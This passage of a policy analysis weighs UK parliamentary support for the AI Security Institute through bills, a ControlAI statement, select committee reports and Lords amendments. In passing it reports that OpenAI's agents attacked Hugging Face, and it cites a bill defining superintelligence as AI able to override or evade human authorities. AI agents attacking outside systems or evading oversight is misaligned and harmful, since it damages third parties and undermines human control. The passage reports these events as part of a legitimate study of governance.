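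Holmes introduced his bill again on 4 March 2025, with Labour in power. The text was unchanged, according to Whittaker's *AI Regulations for the UK?* The bill got no further than first reading, a formality without debate, and lapsed when the session ended on 29 April 2026, a date given in Full Fact's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026). Parliament can carry unfinished bills over into a new session, but normally does so only for government bills.

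He has kept pressing for legislation by other means. He asked ministers in November 2025 when they would introduce a bill, and published a one-page case for one the following February. On 4 June 2026, three weeks after the King's Speech left out AI legislation, he opened a Lords debate on the subject. He has also proposed 48 amendments to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. Any one of these would be weak evidence of commitment, because a peer can introduce a bill at any time and doesn't face re-election. But he has pressed for much the same thing for three years, under governments of both parties that didn't want to grant it, and that is hard to explain unless he is committed to it.

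Holmes's commitment is to regulation, though. His bill would create an AI Authority to align existing regulators and find gaps between them. Holmes argues in *The urgent need for UK AI legislation now* that it would also strengthen duties on transparency, labelling, auditing and the use of copyrighted works. The bill would not fund public research or give UK AISI a legal basis. Under the coding rule for texts, it gets a yes for naming a body and another for making that body permanent, but neither is evidence of support for research because the body is a regulator.

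Holmes also left the text of his bill unchanged when he refiled it in March 2025, so it still had no clause on the institute. The omission was not surprising in the first version, which he wrote in the month when the government founded the institute. But by the time he refiled it, ministers had promised to put the institute into law and then said no more about it, and a clause would have been easy to add and awkward for them to oppose. He may have wanted to keep a bill that peers had already debated, but the institute was evidently not his priority.

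The June debate was also mostly about regulation (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Holmes asked for a bill covering every sector, and Lord McNally, a Liberal Democrat, thanked him for raising the subject. Lord Harper, a Conservative, opposed a single AI regulator and wanted existing regulators to apply common principles. Peers who agree with Holmes or Harper on regulation could still favour either doubling the institute's budget or abolishing the institute.

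### The all-party group and the ControlAI statement

All-party parliamentary groups are Parliament's closest equivalent to congressional caucuses, and membership is about as informative as caucus membership. The group on AI dates from 2017. Its first co-chairs were Stephen Metcalfe, a Conservative who lost his seat in 2024, and Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who has remained active on AI. The group covers AI in general, so its members may care mainly about jobs, schools or copyright.

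A statement organised by ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), is more specific. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* says that superintelligent systems would threaten national and global security, and calls on the government to deliver the binding regulation it promised for the most powerful AI. ControlAI began approaching members of both Houses in late 2024. More than 100 had signed by December 2025, according to TechRepublic's *UK Politicians Push for Tougher AI Controls* (2025), and 125 by early May 2026, according to an outside evaluation, *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* (2026). Fortune (2026) still gave the number as more than 125 on 30 July, after OpenAI had disclosed that its agents attacked Hugging Face. Either the news had not yet brought in many new names or ControlAI was slow to update its count.

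The signatories include the Conservatives Viscount Camrose and John Whittingdale, Labour's Lord Browne and Anneliese Dodds, the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones, Plaid Cymru's Ben Lake, and Baroness Kidron, who belongs to no party. Several are former ministers. Fewer than one in ten of the roughly 1,400 members of the two Houses have signed.

Parliamentarians evidently needed little persuasion to sign. ControlAI reports that it has briefed more than 150 of them and has more than 100 supporters, so if most supporters had a briefing first, about two in three of those briefed signed. Each signature is therefore less informative, as with other signs of support that legislators give on request. The statement also mentions no research function, public body, sum or duration, so it gets four noes under the coding rule. At most, it is fairly weak evidence of support for regulation.

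Signatories' later actions are more useful evidence than their signatures. The evaluation connects the campaign with two debates in the Lords and a cross-party amendment in the Commons. Baroness Berger, a former Labour MP, has taken a leading part in the campaign, according to Fortune. Camrose was the AI minister when the institute began. When questioned in 2023 about the taskforce's shift towards safety, he told a Lords committee that people would adopt AI only if it was safe, according to a UK Parliament transcript. His signature on ControlAI's statement is better evidence of his support than that testimony, because he signed after losing the job, when he no longer had to defend government policy and could have dropped the subject.

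Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, went further in September 2026 by introducing the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI had drafted. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the bill would ban the development and use of superintelligent systems and have the government monitor and restrict their "precursors". It defines superintelligent systems by their ability to damage the country's security by overriding or evading human authorities. Somebody would have to test whether a system could do that, and UK AISI is the obvious candidate, but the bill's purpose is prohibition. Its second reading was due on 13 November. It was unlikely to get much further without government backing, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

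MPs also debated AI safety on 10 December 2025 in Westminster Hall, the Commons' second debating chamber, where they rarely vote. In reply, the minister acknowledged points by Labour's Emily Darlington on standards and the Liberal Democrat Victoria Collins on trust (Parallel Parliament, *AI Safety*, 2025). The debate took place within days of the publicity for ControlAI's hundredth signature, so the two may not be separate signs of interest.

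### Select committees

A committee inquiry takes much more work than a signature. Commons committees have members from several parties, most of them from the governing party, so when a committee asks for something that ministers have refused, some of the government's own MPs have usually backed the request.

The Commons science committee was the first to take up the institute's problems. According to WiredGov, the committee's last substantive report before the 2024 election called on the next government to name any developer that refused to submit new models for testing before release. The recommendation would have cost nothing and given the institute some leverage over companies that didn't have to cooperate. The MPs were supporting evaluation itself, which they had no need to mention.

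The Lords' Communications and Digital Committee was less friendly. It argued in early 2024 that the government's narrow focus on AI safety could leave Britain behind, as Tech Monitor reported. Its chair, Baroness Stowell, accepted that the risks needed attention but wanted a proportionate response. The institute was only a few months old and safety was its whole purpose, so this was close to an attack on its mission. It also shows that cross-party agreement can work against a programme.

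The Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose six MPs and six peers included Sobel, began an inquiry into AI in 2025 and questioned regulators, technology companies and Narayan. On 14 September 2026 it called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. A government update on AI a week earlier had listed no bill on frontier (the most advanced) models. The committee continued this work through a change of parliamentary session and of prime minister, which is a good sign of persistence. But the UK Parliament's *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* page describes an inquiry into what regulation might be needed to protect human rights, so a member could fully support it without having an opinion on UK AISI.

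The Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has addressed evaluation in more detail. Its report *Guardrails for Growth* calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session and lists ten weaknesses in the present arrangements. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, three of the ten are that nobody has legal power to examine models, that nobody independent verifies developers' safety claims, and that companies don't have to undergo outside assessment before deploying high-risk systems. The committee also notes that UK AISI depends on companies' voluntary cooperation and on its ability to attract talent.

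It proposes a new regulator, separate from the institute, with powers to require independent checks, pause dangerous training and block releases. The institute would supply technical evidence, ministers would decide which risks to accept, and the regulator would enforce the rules. This division makes sense because companies may share more with scientists who can't punish them. It would also give the institute a permanent role in a legal system. But the recommendations that the Society describes don't include more money for the institute or a statute of its own. If ministers created the regulator without increasing the total budget, the two bodies would compete for the same testers.

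Burnham's reorganisation has also made scrutiny harder. *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024) gives the remit of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee as the expenditure, administration and policy of DSIT, which then included the institute. DSIT no longer exists, and the institute now belongs to the Cabinet Office, while the committee that has just written about it shadows the business department. Narayan works in both departments, so the committee can still question him. But the MPs who have learned how the institute works may no longer be the ones who examine its accounts.

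### Legal powers for the institute

Three amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, proposed in the Lords, are the nearest thing to an authorization. They concern statutory powers specifically for UK AISI and come from Lord Tarassenko, an Oxford engineering professor who belongs to no party. According to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*, his reasons include the July attack on Hugging Face. He chose to amend a government bill, which is far more likely to become law than a private member's bill.

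He risked little by proposing them. A vote would be better evidence of support, especially if Labour peers had to defy their party's instructions to back the institute. The government can lose votes in the Lords because no party has a majority there. The Commons usually reverses such defeats, but ministers sometimes offer a compromise to save time. When Mondaq's article appeared, the government was resisting another peer's amendment for a single cyber regulator. It might be more willing to concede the institute's powers, since Labour promised the institute a statute after the 2024 election and Labour ministers regularly praise it.

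Tarassenko's amendments are also recent, and they followed a summer of alarming incidents. Holmes, Sobel and Camrose have all returned to AI safety in some form after a change of session or government, but mainly to ask for regulation. We know of no MP or peer who has pressed for UK AISI's legal status or budget in more than one session. Tarassenko would be the first if ministers reject his amendments and he brings them back after the next King's Speech.
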